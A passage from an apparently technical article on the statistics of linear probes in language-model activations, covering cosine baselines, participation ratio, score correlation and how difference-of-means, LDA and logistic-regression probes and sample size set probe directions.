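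A more selective experiment rotated small sets of directions at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the network. Rotating the 12 leading directions changed the first generated token in 64% of the outputs that changed at all. Rotating the roughly 45 strongest remaining directions changed nearly all the outputs eventually, but only 23% of those changes began at the first token. Rotating 12 random directions left two thirds of the outputs essentially the same. In this experiment, directions with more variance across prompts therefore affected the output sooner, but the weaker ones also had a substantial effect.

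Guda then selected directions in the remainder by how much the activations along them changed from one token to the next during generation, using 64 directions in nine of the models and 10 in the other. Rotating these made 92% of the outputs incoherent. These directions have low variance across the last tokens of different prompts, but they vary strongly within a single text. A direction that ranks low in variance on one set of inputs can therefore rank much higher on another.

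Low variance can also make a direction useful to a probe, so effective dimension does not limit how many properties linear probes can read. A small gap between the class means still gives a large separation if the scatter within each class is small too. In the invented spectrum of the previous section, a property that shifts the activation by one unit along a tail direction with variance 0.1 gives a separation of 3.2 and an AUROC of about 0.99. The same shift along the top direction, with variance 1,000, gives a separation of 0.03, and the probe barely beats chance.

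### Which measures grow with width

The evidence of growth is clearest for entropy rank, which grows nearly as fast as feed-forward width in small models. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance should also grow when widening adds a long tail of weak directions, as in the power-law calculation. PR grows much more slowly in feed-forward layers. It shows no consistent growth with width in instruction-tuned residual streams, but the prompt sets are too small and uniform to rule out some growth, and the base-model results weakly suggest it. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue should change least, because weak directions add little to the trace.

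A wide network can therefore have thousands of weak directions while a handful of strong ones still account for most of the variance.

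## What covariance does to inner products between unrelated directions

A raw cosine or score correlation means little without a baseline, which is the value two unrelated directions would give.

Two directions are *unrelated* if they are drawn independently at random from the same distribution. If that distribution is symmetric about zero, positive and negative cosines are equally likely and average to zero. The *typical* cosine below is therefore the root-mean-square value, which equals the standard deviation when the mean cosine is zero.

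### The isotropic baseline

Suppose first that every direction is equally likely. Rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so we can rotate the space until $u$ points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of $v$, scaled to length 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value, so

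$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(u,v)] = \frac{1}{d}.$$

The typical raw cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 at width 8,192. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) derives this baseline the same way for cosines inside language models.

The cosine $z$ between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a density proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$, which is very close to a normal curve at any realistic width. At width 8,192, 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033, or within two degrees of a right angle. *One-step Noisy Label Mitigation* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) calculates that at width 1,024, about 99.86% of pairs fall between −0.1 and 0.1.

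### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

A space of width $d$ has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The standard argument starts from a bound on one random pair. The probability that its cosine is at least $\varepsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Now draw $n$ random directions, which form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs:

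$$P(\text{some pair exceeds } \varepsilon) \;\leq\; n(n-1)\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This is below 1 whenever $n \leq e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, so there must be a set of that many directions with all pairwise cosines below $\varepsilon$. With a tenth as many directions, a random draw succeeds at least 99% of the time.

| Width | Typical raw cosine | Directions with all cosines below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
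| 100 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 12 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | about 28,000 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | about 780 million |

Doubling the width squares the guaranteed number of directions, and tightening the tolerance reduces it just as fast. At width 8,192 and a tolerance of 0.05, this argument guarantees only 167 directions, fewer than the 8,192 exactly perpendicular axes. The entry for width 100 is useless for the same reason. That space has 100 perpendicular axes, but the cosine of a random pair of directions exceeds 0.1 in magnitude about a third of the time.

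The count is also a good estimate of how many random directions can be drawn before some pair's cosine reaches $\varepsilon$. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of the smallest angle among $n$ random directions. To leading order, the largest cosine is $\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ again. For 10,000 random directions at width 8,192, the largest of the 50 million cosines would be about 0.067, or slightly less with the smaller terms included. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) represents words by random vectors and relies on the same exponential capacity to keep chance similarities rare.

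The *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* (1984) generalises this. It states that a linear map can take any $n$ points, from a space of any dimension, to a space whose dimension is a constant times $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, while changing every pairwise distance by a factor of at most $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Such a map can take $n$ perpendicular unit vectors to $n$ nearly perpendicular ones, and a random projection usually works. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) shows that after random projection to $q$ dimensions, a cosine of $\rho$ becomes approximately normally distributed around $\rho$, with standard deviation $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{q}$. For perpendicular vectors this is $1/\sqrt{q}$, the isotropic baseline. In that paper's simulation with 100 dimensions and a true cosine of 0.154, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the projected cosine can easily be 0 or 0.3.

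These results explain how a network can store many features in superposition, but they are based on the number of coordinates and don't account for how much the activations vary along each one.

### Vectors with an uneven spectrum

Now let two vectors $a$ and $b$ be independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, as centred activations would be. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, worked out their cosine in order to compare the effects of drugs on cells. Rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and coordinate $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$. The inner product is the sum of the products $a_ib_i$. Each product has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i^2$, so the inner product has variance $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. The expected squared length of each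 vector is $\sum_i\lambda_i$. If the lengths vary little, the product of the two lengths is always close to $\sum_i\lambda_i$, and dividing by it gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[\cos(a,b)] \;\approx\; \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

The typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, with the participation ratio in place of the width. The two formulas agree when all eigenvalues are equal. Smith and colleagues also show that equal eigenvalues minimize the variance. They call this result the "isotropic principle".

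They tested the formula by simulation, drawing 2,000 normally distributed vectors at a time in 100 to 1,000 dimensions with randomly chosen covariance eigenvalues. The predicted and simulated variances had a correlation of 0.9995, with the largest deviations at 100 dimensions. Correlation cannot detect a constant proportional error, but the derivation makes one unlikely when PR is large. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) provides a check on real data. After a transformation that equalises the variances of 300-dimensional embeddings, the cosines of 10,000 random pairs had an inverse variance of 309.7, close to the expected 300.

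The only approximation is in the lengths. For normally distributed vectors, the squared length has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\mathrm{PR}}$. That is about 10% in the reduced example of the first section, where PR is 194, and about 60% in the full spectrum, where PR is 5.7. The formula therefore works when PR is large, but a large width alone is not enough.

In high-dimensional statistics, this requirement is called the *sphericity condition*. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) defines it as $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2 \to 0$ as the width grows, which is the same as PR growing without limit. *Exact distribution-free tests of spherical symmetry applicable to high dimensional data* (2024) shows that, under this condition, all the vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one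 another, as if they came from a spherical distribution.

*PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) gives examples of spectra that behave this way, including some in which a few eigenvalues grow, but more slowly than the width. If the top eigenvalue grows in proportion to the width, it keeps a fixed share of the variance, and PR stays bounded as the layer widens. The residual-stream measurements in the previous section give no reason to assume that PR grows without limit in language models.

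### Score correlation as a cosine

The results so far concern angles between vectors. They extend to probe scores because the score correlation equals the covariance-weighted cosine, as the first section stated without proof. To prove it, let two probes have scores $s_u = u\cdot x + b_u$ and $s_v = v\cdot x + b_v$ over inputs with mean activation $\bar{x}$. Subtracting the mean score removes the constants and leaves $u\cdot(x-\bar{x})$ and $v\cdot(x-\bar{x})$. Their covariance is

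$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n u^\top(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top v \;=\; u^\top\Sigma v,$$

and setting $v = u$ gives the variance $u^\top\Sigma u$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation on one side and the covariance-weighted cosine on the other. The proof doesn't assume that the activations are normally distributed or that the probes are any good. It fails only if a probe gives every input the same score, in which case the correlation is undefined.

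The score correlation between two probes is the cosine between their directions after each is multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, the matrix with the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$ and the square roots of its eigenvalues. This follows from the identity because $u^\top\Sigma v$ is the ordinary inner product of $\Sigma^{1/2}u$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}v$. If $u$ and $v$ are isotropic random directions, $\Sigma^{1/2}u$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}v$ each have covariance proportional to $\Sigma$. The result of Smith and colleagues then applies, and the typical score correlation is about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, even though the typical cosine between $u$ and $v$ themselves is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

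The literature uses the name "Mahalanobis cosine similarity" for two different formulas. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, apply it to probe directions and weight by $\Sigma$, as above, while *Extraction and Integration of Genetic Networks from Short-Profile Omic Data Sets* applies it to data vectors and weights by the inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$. Both are correct for their purpose, because *whitening* the data changes activations and probe directions in opposite ways. Whitening multiplies each activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that every direction has variance 1. The probe direction must then be multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to leave the scores unchanged.

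Weighting by the inverse covariance instead of the covariance can reverse a conclusion. In the first section's example, with variances 100 and 1 and probes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.98. Weighting by the inverse covariance would give −0.98.

### Three kinds of unrelated direction

The distribution of probe directions depends on how the probes arise, so "random" needs a more exact definition. If the directions have covariance $C$, the typical raw cosine is about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(C)}$, and the typical score correlation is about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\Sigma^{1/2}C\Sigma^{1/2})}$. Three choices of $C$ cover most of what people might mean by "random".

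*Isotropic* directions have $C = I$, the identity matrix. Directions *drawn like the data* have $C = \Sigma$. Examples are the difference between two randomly chosen activations and the difference between the means of two random groups of activations. *Whitened* directions have $C = \Sigma^{-1}$ and are chosen at random in whitened activation space, then converted back to the original coordinates. The table gives the formulas' results for the reduced example, which has 99 eigenvalues of 10 and 3,996 of 0.1.

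| Unrelated directions | Typical raw cosine | Typical score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | $1/\sqrt{d}$ = 0.016 | $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\Sigma)}$ = 0.07 |
| Drawn like the data | $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\Sigma)}$ = 0.07 | $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\Sigma^2)}$ = 0.10 |
| Whitened | $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\Sigma^{-1})}$ = 0.016 | $1/\sqrt{d}$ = 0.016 |

Isotropic and whitened directions have the same typical raw cosine, but the score correlations of the isotropic ones are more than four times as large. Directions drawn like the data have larger raw cosines and score correlations. They already put more weight on the strong directions, and the score correlations weight those directions again by the activation variance. Squaring the eigenvalues makes the tail negligible, so $\mathrm{PR}(\Sigma^2)$ is almost exactly 100, close to the number of strong directions.

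Ten isotropic probes form 45 pairs. In the reduced example, almost certainly no pair would have a raw cosine above 0.1, which is more than six standard deviations from zero, but about seven pairs would have a score correlation above 0.1 in absolute value. A correlation of 0.1 is still small, so the ten probes would be close to independent for most purposes. An uneven spectrum only slightly reduces the independence of random probes as long as PR is in the hundreds.

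Deliberately chosen probes can be uncorrelated even when the PR is low. If $\Sigma$ has full rank, mapping the $d$ axes of the whitened space back to the original space gives $d$ probes with exactly uncorrelated scores. Effective dimension describes score correlations for directions chosen without regard to $\Sigma$. Fitted probes depend on the data in ways that vary with the training method, so they need not match any row of the table.

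### When one direction dominates

If a single direction has a large share of the variance, the lengths of random vectors vary too much for the approximation to be accurate. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the covariance avoids this problem. If $M$ is the covariance of the scaled vectors and the original distribution is symmetric about zero, the mean squared cosine between two independent draws is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$, which equals $1/\mathrm{PR}(M)$ because the eigenvalues of $M$ sum to 1. In general, $M$ has no simple formula. *Projected Normal Distribution* (2025) develops approximations to the mean and covariance of normally distributed vectors after this scaling, and tests them in up to 48 dimensions.

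In the full spectrum of the first section, the top direction has 42% of the variance before scaling but only about 29% after, because vectors that extend far along it are also long and shrink the most. For isotropic probes, the typical score correlation is then about 0.30, whereas $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ would give 0.42. The approximation is too high, but 0.30 is still four times the value in the reduced example and nineteen times the typical raw cosine of 0.016.

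Directions drawn like the data are much less independent. In the full spectrum, their typical raw cosine is 0.30 and their typical score correlation is about 0.88. Most such pairs give nearly identical or nearly opposite scores, depending on whether the two directions point the same way along the dominant axis. For whitened directions, both values remain at 0.016.

The Qwen3-0.6B layer that Wang measured is more extreme, with 99.5% of its variance in one direction. If the remaining 0.5% is spread over many directions, two isotropic probes would typically have a raw cosine of 0.03 and a score correlation of about 0.9. Almost all of that correlation would come from the few tokens with massive activations.

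When PR is small, it does not by itself determine how strongly probe scores correlate. Guda found a PR of about 4 for nearly the whole residual stream on tightly constrained prompts. If four directions shared all the variance equally, the typical score correlation of isotropic probes would be exactly 0.5. If one direction had half the variance and many weak ones shared the rest, PR would still be 4, but the typical correlation would be about 0.34. Either correlation is large enough to matter when averaging probes.

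### Why a small raw cosine is weak evidence

At width 8,192, almost any two directions chosen independently have a raw cosine near zero. A near-zero cosine between two probes is evidence against shared errors only if probes that share errors would be unlikely to have one, which is often not the case.

Suppose two probes in the reduced example share a unit vector along one of the strong directions, and each has its own random component of length 5 spread over the 3,996 weak directions. The shared part contributes 1 to the inner product and each probe has squared length 26, so the raw cosine is about 0.04, which is within three standard deviations of zero for isotropic directions. The shared part contributes variance 10 to each probe's scores and the random part contributes 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, so the score correlation is 10/12.5 = 0.80. The probes are nearly perpendicular because most of their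 length lies in directions where the activations hardly vary.

In a related warning about their own result, Smith and colleagues note that adding features of pure noise makes the cosines between unrelated vectors smaller without making related vectors easier to recognise.

Ying and colleagues compared the raw and covariance-weighted cosines on synthetic data with 500 to 1,000 coordinates and a low effective dimension. They trained one probe, constructed others at various angles to it, and measured the AUROC of each on the same test set. Across five data distributions, some with heavy tails or skew, the covariance-weighted cosine accounted for at least 95.7% of the variance in AUROC, while the raw cosine accounted for between 1.2% and 55.3%. The simulated data had few strong directions by design, so the results show how badly the raw cosine can fail but not how often it does. They computed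 $\Sigma$ from the whole test set, so their measure is a score correlation rather than an error correlation.

### Choosing a null distribution

The *null distribution* of a cosine is the distribution of values that unrelated vectors would produce. Researchers often calculate it as if the vectors were isotropic. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), for example, treats cosines between embeddings as significant when they are more than three isotropic standard deviations from zero. If the vectors were isotropic, only 0.3% of unrelated pairs would exceed this threshold. For vectors from the same distribution as the data in the reduced example, the threshold would be 0.047 and the true standard deviation 0.07, so about half of all unrelated pairs would count as significant.

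A non-zero mean causes a separate problem, the one behind the "narrow cone" claims in the first section. By the approximation of Smith and colleagues, the average cosine between vectors with mean $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a,b)] \;\approx\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

An uneven spectrum spreads cosines more widely around zero, while a nonzero mean shifts their average away from zero. Both effects are often called "anisotropy". If the activations in the reduced example had a mean of length 31.6, the average cosine between them would be 0.42.

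Offsets of this kind are common. Li and colleagues fed randomly generated pairs into two models that place images and text in a shared space, and found average cosines of 0.215 for CLIP and 0.087 for ALIGN. A cosine of 0.2 between two CLIP embeddings is therefore not evidence that they are related. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that most of the language, speech and vision transformers they tested had some layers where the average cosine exceeded the 95th percentile of the isotropic distribution. They could not always trace the high values to a common offset. Probe directions can also share an offset if something in their training pushes them all the same way.

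One remedy is to change the vectors so that the isotropic null applies. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening word embeddings before running the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures social bias by comparing cosines between sets of words. The equivalent for probes is the covariance-weighted cosine. Its null is $1/\sqrt{d}$ only for whitened directions and is about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ for isotropic ones.

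The other remedy is to build the null distribution from the procedure that produced the vectors. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* does this for patterns of brain activity estimated separately in different people. It randomly rotates each person's set of patterns and recomputes the similarities between people, so the null distribution includes any similarity that comes from the overall structure of the data. For a fitted probe, the analogous null is the distribution of cosines between probes trained in the same way on shuffled labels.

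The isotropic null is still appropriate for purely geometric questions. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* uses it to check whether fitted weights lie closer to the first principal component than a random direction would. A cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude shows that two probes are about as close to perpendicular as random directions are, but it doesn't show whether their scores are correlated.

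Supporting a claim that two probes make independent errors requires measuring the correlation between their errors, and the null distribution of that correlation depends on the number of test inputs. Smith and colleagues note that a Pearson correlation is a cosine in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of observations. If two probes have independent errors, their measured correlation over $m$ inputs of one class therefore has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, regardless of the width or PR. With 200 inputs, this standard deviation is 0.07, as large as the typical correlation between isotropic probes in the reduced example. Among 100 probes with independent errors, the largest of the 4,950 correlations measured over those 200 inputs would be about 0.27 in absolute value. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.07 takes well over a thousand inputs of the same class.

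## How the training method and sample size set a probe's direction

A fitted probe's direction depends on the concept it targets, the fitting method, the strength of regularisation and the training sample. A difference in any of the last three can make two probes for the same concept nearly perpendicular.

Researchers commonly fit linear probes in one of three ways, and Ying and colleagues tried all three and chose logistic regression. Each method starts from activations labelled positive or negative. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean activations of the two classes, and let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The *within-class covariance*, $\Sigma_W$, is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size.

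### Difference of means

The simplest method sets the probe direction to the difference between the class means, $w = \delta$. It does not use a covariance matrix, so it does not account for how widely the examples of a class scatter along each direction.

Suppose the full spectrum from the first section describes the variance within each class. The class means differ by 50 units along the top direction, which has variance 1,000, and by 0.5 units along one tail direction, which has variance 0.1. Each gap is 1.58 standard deviations, so the two directions are equally informative, but the difference-of-means probe gives the top direction 100 times the weight of the tail direction. The probe therefore separates the classes by 1.58 standard deviations, with an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as using the top direction alone.

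High-variance directions can also contribute to $\delta$ without carrying much information about the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found an extreme case in the language model Gemma-3-12B. They fitted probes for truthfulness on true and false answers to benchmark questions, and probes for sentiment on Yelp reviews. The difference-of-means probes had held-out AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, while probes that adjusted for the covariance of the same activations reached 0.97 and 0.98. They conclude that, for sentiment, most of the length of Gemma's $\delta$ lies along directions that do not carry the concept.

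### Linear discriminant analysis

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) makes that adjustment by multiplying $\delta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta.$$

Multiplying $\delta$ by $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ divides its component along each eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$ by the variance in that direction. The resulting probe has the largest separation of any linear probe, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta}$. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier of any kind has a higher AUROC.

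In the example above, LDA gives the top direction a weight of 50/1,000 = 0.05 and the tail direction a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is 100 times as large. The separation rises to 2.24 and the AUROC to 0.94. The raw cosine between the LDA probe and the difference-of-means probe is 0.02, although both come from the same two class means. Their error correlation is 0.71, because the top direction still supplies half the variance of the LDA scores.

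The cosine between these two directions is always positive, but it can be very small. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_W$, the cosine is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(\kappa+1)$. The example, where $\kappa$ is 10,000, reaches this minimum. In the reduced example, where $\kappa$ is 100, the cosine could not fall below 0.20.

In practice, researchers often estimate $\Sigma_W$ from fewer examples than it has rows, and the estimate then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

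$$w_\gamma \propto (\Sigma_W + \gamma I)^{-1}\delta.$$

This divides each component of $\delta$ by its variance plus $\gamma$. In the reduced example, plain LDA amplifies components along weak directions 100 times as much as those along strong ones. If $\gamma$ equals the average variance per coordinate, 0.34, this factor drops to 24. If $\gamma$ is 100 times larger, the factor is 1.3 and the probe is almost a difference of means.

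Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of $\gamma$, from a thousandth to a thousand times the average variance, in Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Held-out AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when $\gamma$ was close to the average variance, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the plain mean difference. The directions at the small-$\gamma$ end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\delta$, so changing one regularisation setting turned the probe by about 63° to 76° on the same data.

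More covariance adjustment is not always better. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, shrinking $\gamma$ to zero leaves only the part of $\delta$ in directions along which training examples of the same class do not vary. All training examples in a class then get the same score, but this perfect separation may not carry over to new inputs.

### Regularised logistic regression

Logistic regression converts the score $s_i = w\cdot x_i + b$ into a probability and chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels. With labels $y_i$ of 1 and −1, it minimises

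$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_is_i}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method, which optimises classification over all the training activations, with the difference of means, which depends only on the class centres.

A strong penalty removes most of that contrast. When $w$ is close to zero and the classes are balanced, every example has a predicted probability of about one half. Each positive activation $x_i$ then pulls the weights by $x_i/2$, and each negative one by $-x_i/2$. The total pull is $n\delta/4$, which the penalty balances at

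$$w \approx \frac{n}{4\alpha}\,\delta.$$

A strongly regularised logistic probe points along the difference between the class means. With a weak penalty and plenty of data, it approaches the LDA direction if the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, some hyperplane usually separates the training classes perfectly, and a weakly regularised probe instead tends towards the direction that separates them by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary.

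Researchers often scale each coordinate to unit variance before fitting, which also changes the direction that a strong penalty produces. In the original coordinates, the strong-penalty limit is then proportional to $\delta_i/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $i$. This resembles LDA with the correlations between coordinates left out.

The methods can also agree closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic and difference-of-means directions layer by layer in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the mean cosine was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The paper attributes the lower value to this overlap, which rotates the logistic boundary away from the mean difference. A strong penalty would also produce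 high cosines, so close agreement does not show that the covariance is even.

### Three methods on the same conflicts

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared all three methods on a harder property. They trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow, such as a system prompt that required JSON and a user message that required plain prose. The data covered 41 kinds of conflict in many wordings. They balanced the two outcomes and read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

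| Method | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 14 |
| LDA | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |

The mean absolute cosine was 0.022 between the difference-of-means and LDA directions, 0.069 between difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between LDA and logistic regression. These are averages across layers, whereas each accuracy comes from that method's best layer, so the cosines do not describe the angles between the three probes in the table.

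The probes' accuracies differ by up to 16 percentage points, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the probes "classification-equivalent". The paper also describes their directions as distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane, but a hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction, apart from its sign and length. A classifier given only the kind of conflict, the wording styles and which side had which instruction reached 0.80. The difference-of-means probe did only slightly better, so it may have detected little more than the type of prompt.

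If both methods use the same activations, the LDA direction is $\delta$ multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, so the cosine of 0.022 is not evidence of two concepts, even though it is not far above the 0.012 that isotropic random directions would average at this width. By the bound above, a cosine this low requires variances that differ by a factor of about 8,000 or more, which is plausible for a residual stream with a few dominant directions.

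Weak regularisation probably contributed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only $10^{-6}$ to the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per coordinate at layer 14 of the same model, although on different texts. If the average variance was similar in both studies, the added term was about a ten-thousandth of it, and the method was close to plain LDA.

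The cosines had the same ordering in two other models. The mean absolute cosine between the difference-of-means and LDA directions was 0.052 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.031 in gpt-oss-20b, while between LDA and logistic regression it was 0.334 and 0.367. The cosines and accuracies were less closely matched by token position in these models, because the cosines come from the last prompt token and the best LDA accuracies from generated tokens. This mismatch matters because probes trained at the end of the system prompt performed near chance at other positions.

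### Weights and signal patterns

A probe can give a large weight to a coordinate that carries no information about the concept. Haufe and colleagues (2014), whom Sadeghi and Becker cite, explain this in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They distinguish a classifier's weights, which extract a signal from the data, from the *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

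In a simple example, two coordinates each have variance 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.9. The concept shifts only the first coordinate, by one unit, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. The LDA weights are proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. The second coordinate carries no signal by itself, but subtracting 0.9 times it from the first removes most of the noise and raises the separation between the classes from 1 to 2.29. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same effect in brain decoders, which put weight on sources with no relevant activity to cancel correlated noise.

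The remedy is to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance of the data, $a = \Sigma w$. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses this formula to turn "backward" models, which infer a label from data, into "forward" models, which describe how the data arise. Up to a constant, each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* computes $a$ this way, from the covariance between a model's predictions and its inputs.

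For an LDA probe, the pattern is the difference of means. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs are positive, the covariance over all inputs is $\Sigma = \Sigma_W + p(1-p)\delta\delta^\top$, and therefore

$$\Sigma\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta\right)\delta.$$

The quantity in brackets is a number, so the result points along $\delta$. The LDA direction therefore gives the weights and the difference-of-means direction gives the pattern of the same signal, even when the cosine between them is small.

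The distinction matters in practice for *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to $\delta$ than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

Score correlations are still needed to test whether two probes make the same errors. The cosine between the patterns $\Sigma u$ and $\Sigma v$ weights each direction by its squared variance, so high-variance directions count even more than they do in the score correlation.

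### Sampling noise

Two probes can also diverge when the concept, method and settings are all the same. Suppose two researchers fit difference-of-means probes on separate balanced samples of $n$ examples. Each class has $n/2$ examples, so its sample mean has error covariance $2\Sigma_W/n$. Subtracting the two means adds their errors, and each probe is

$$w = \delta + e, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(e) = \frac{4\,\Sigma_W}{n}.$$

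The errors $e$ of the two probes are independent and average zero, so the expected inner product between the probes is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The noise adds $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/n$ to the expected squared length of each. The expected cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/n}.$$

Only the total variance enters this formula, so thousands of weak directions can lower the cosine even if none has much effect on the scores. The same argument gives a formula for the score correlation, with $\delta^\top\Sigma_W\delta$ replacing $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W^2)$ replacing the trace.

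Suppose the within-class covariance is that of the reduced example, with trace 1,389.6, and $\delta$ has squared length 50 and lies along one of the strong directions. A probe with exactly $\delta$ as its direction would then have an AUROC of 0.94.

| Examples per probe | Raw cosine | Error correlation | AUROC of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
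| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With 100 training examples, both probes work well even though the angle between them is about 62°. Their errors correlate at only 0.56, so part of this difference is real diversity. That diversity comes from noise in two estimates of the same direction, so more training data removes it and improves both probes.

LDA is much more sensitive to sampling noise. Dividing by the variance amplifies the errors along the 3,996 weak directions 100 times as much as the signal along the strong one. Even if both researchers knew $\Sigma_W$ exactly, their LDA probes, each fitted on 1,000 examples, would have an expected cosine of about 0.003. Each probe would still have an AUROC of 0.78, and their errors would correlate at 0.23. Regularisation reduces this noise, which is one reason it often improves a probe.

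Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four language models in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used pairs of messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, each with one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic. They split 15 topics into two groups 100 times, computed a difference-of-means direction from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two directions across splits. Each direction came from only 28 or 32 pairs.

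At the final token, the mean cosine between directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Logistic probes at the same layers predicted sentiment better than chance in every case. In the smallest Gemma model, the Yoruba directions had a mean cosine of 0.10, while a probe classified 62.5% of messages correctly.

Logistic weights were less reproducible than mean differences in all 23 comparisons. For English messages in the same Gemma model, with activations averaged over tokens, the mean cosine was 0.72 for mean differences and 0.18 for logistic weights, although a logistic probe at that layer reached 94% accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because Said and colleagues chose the layers based on how reproducible the mean differences were.

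### Checking what a low cosine means

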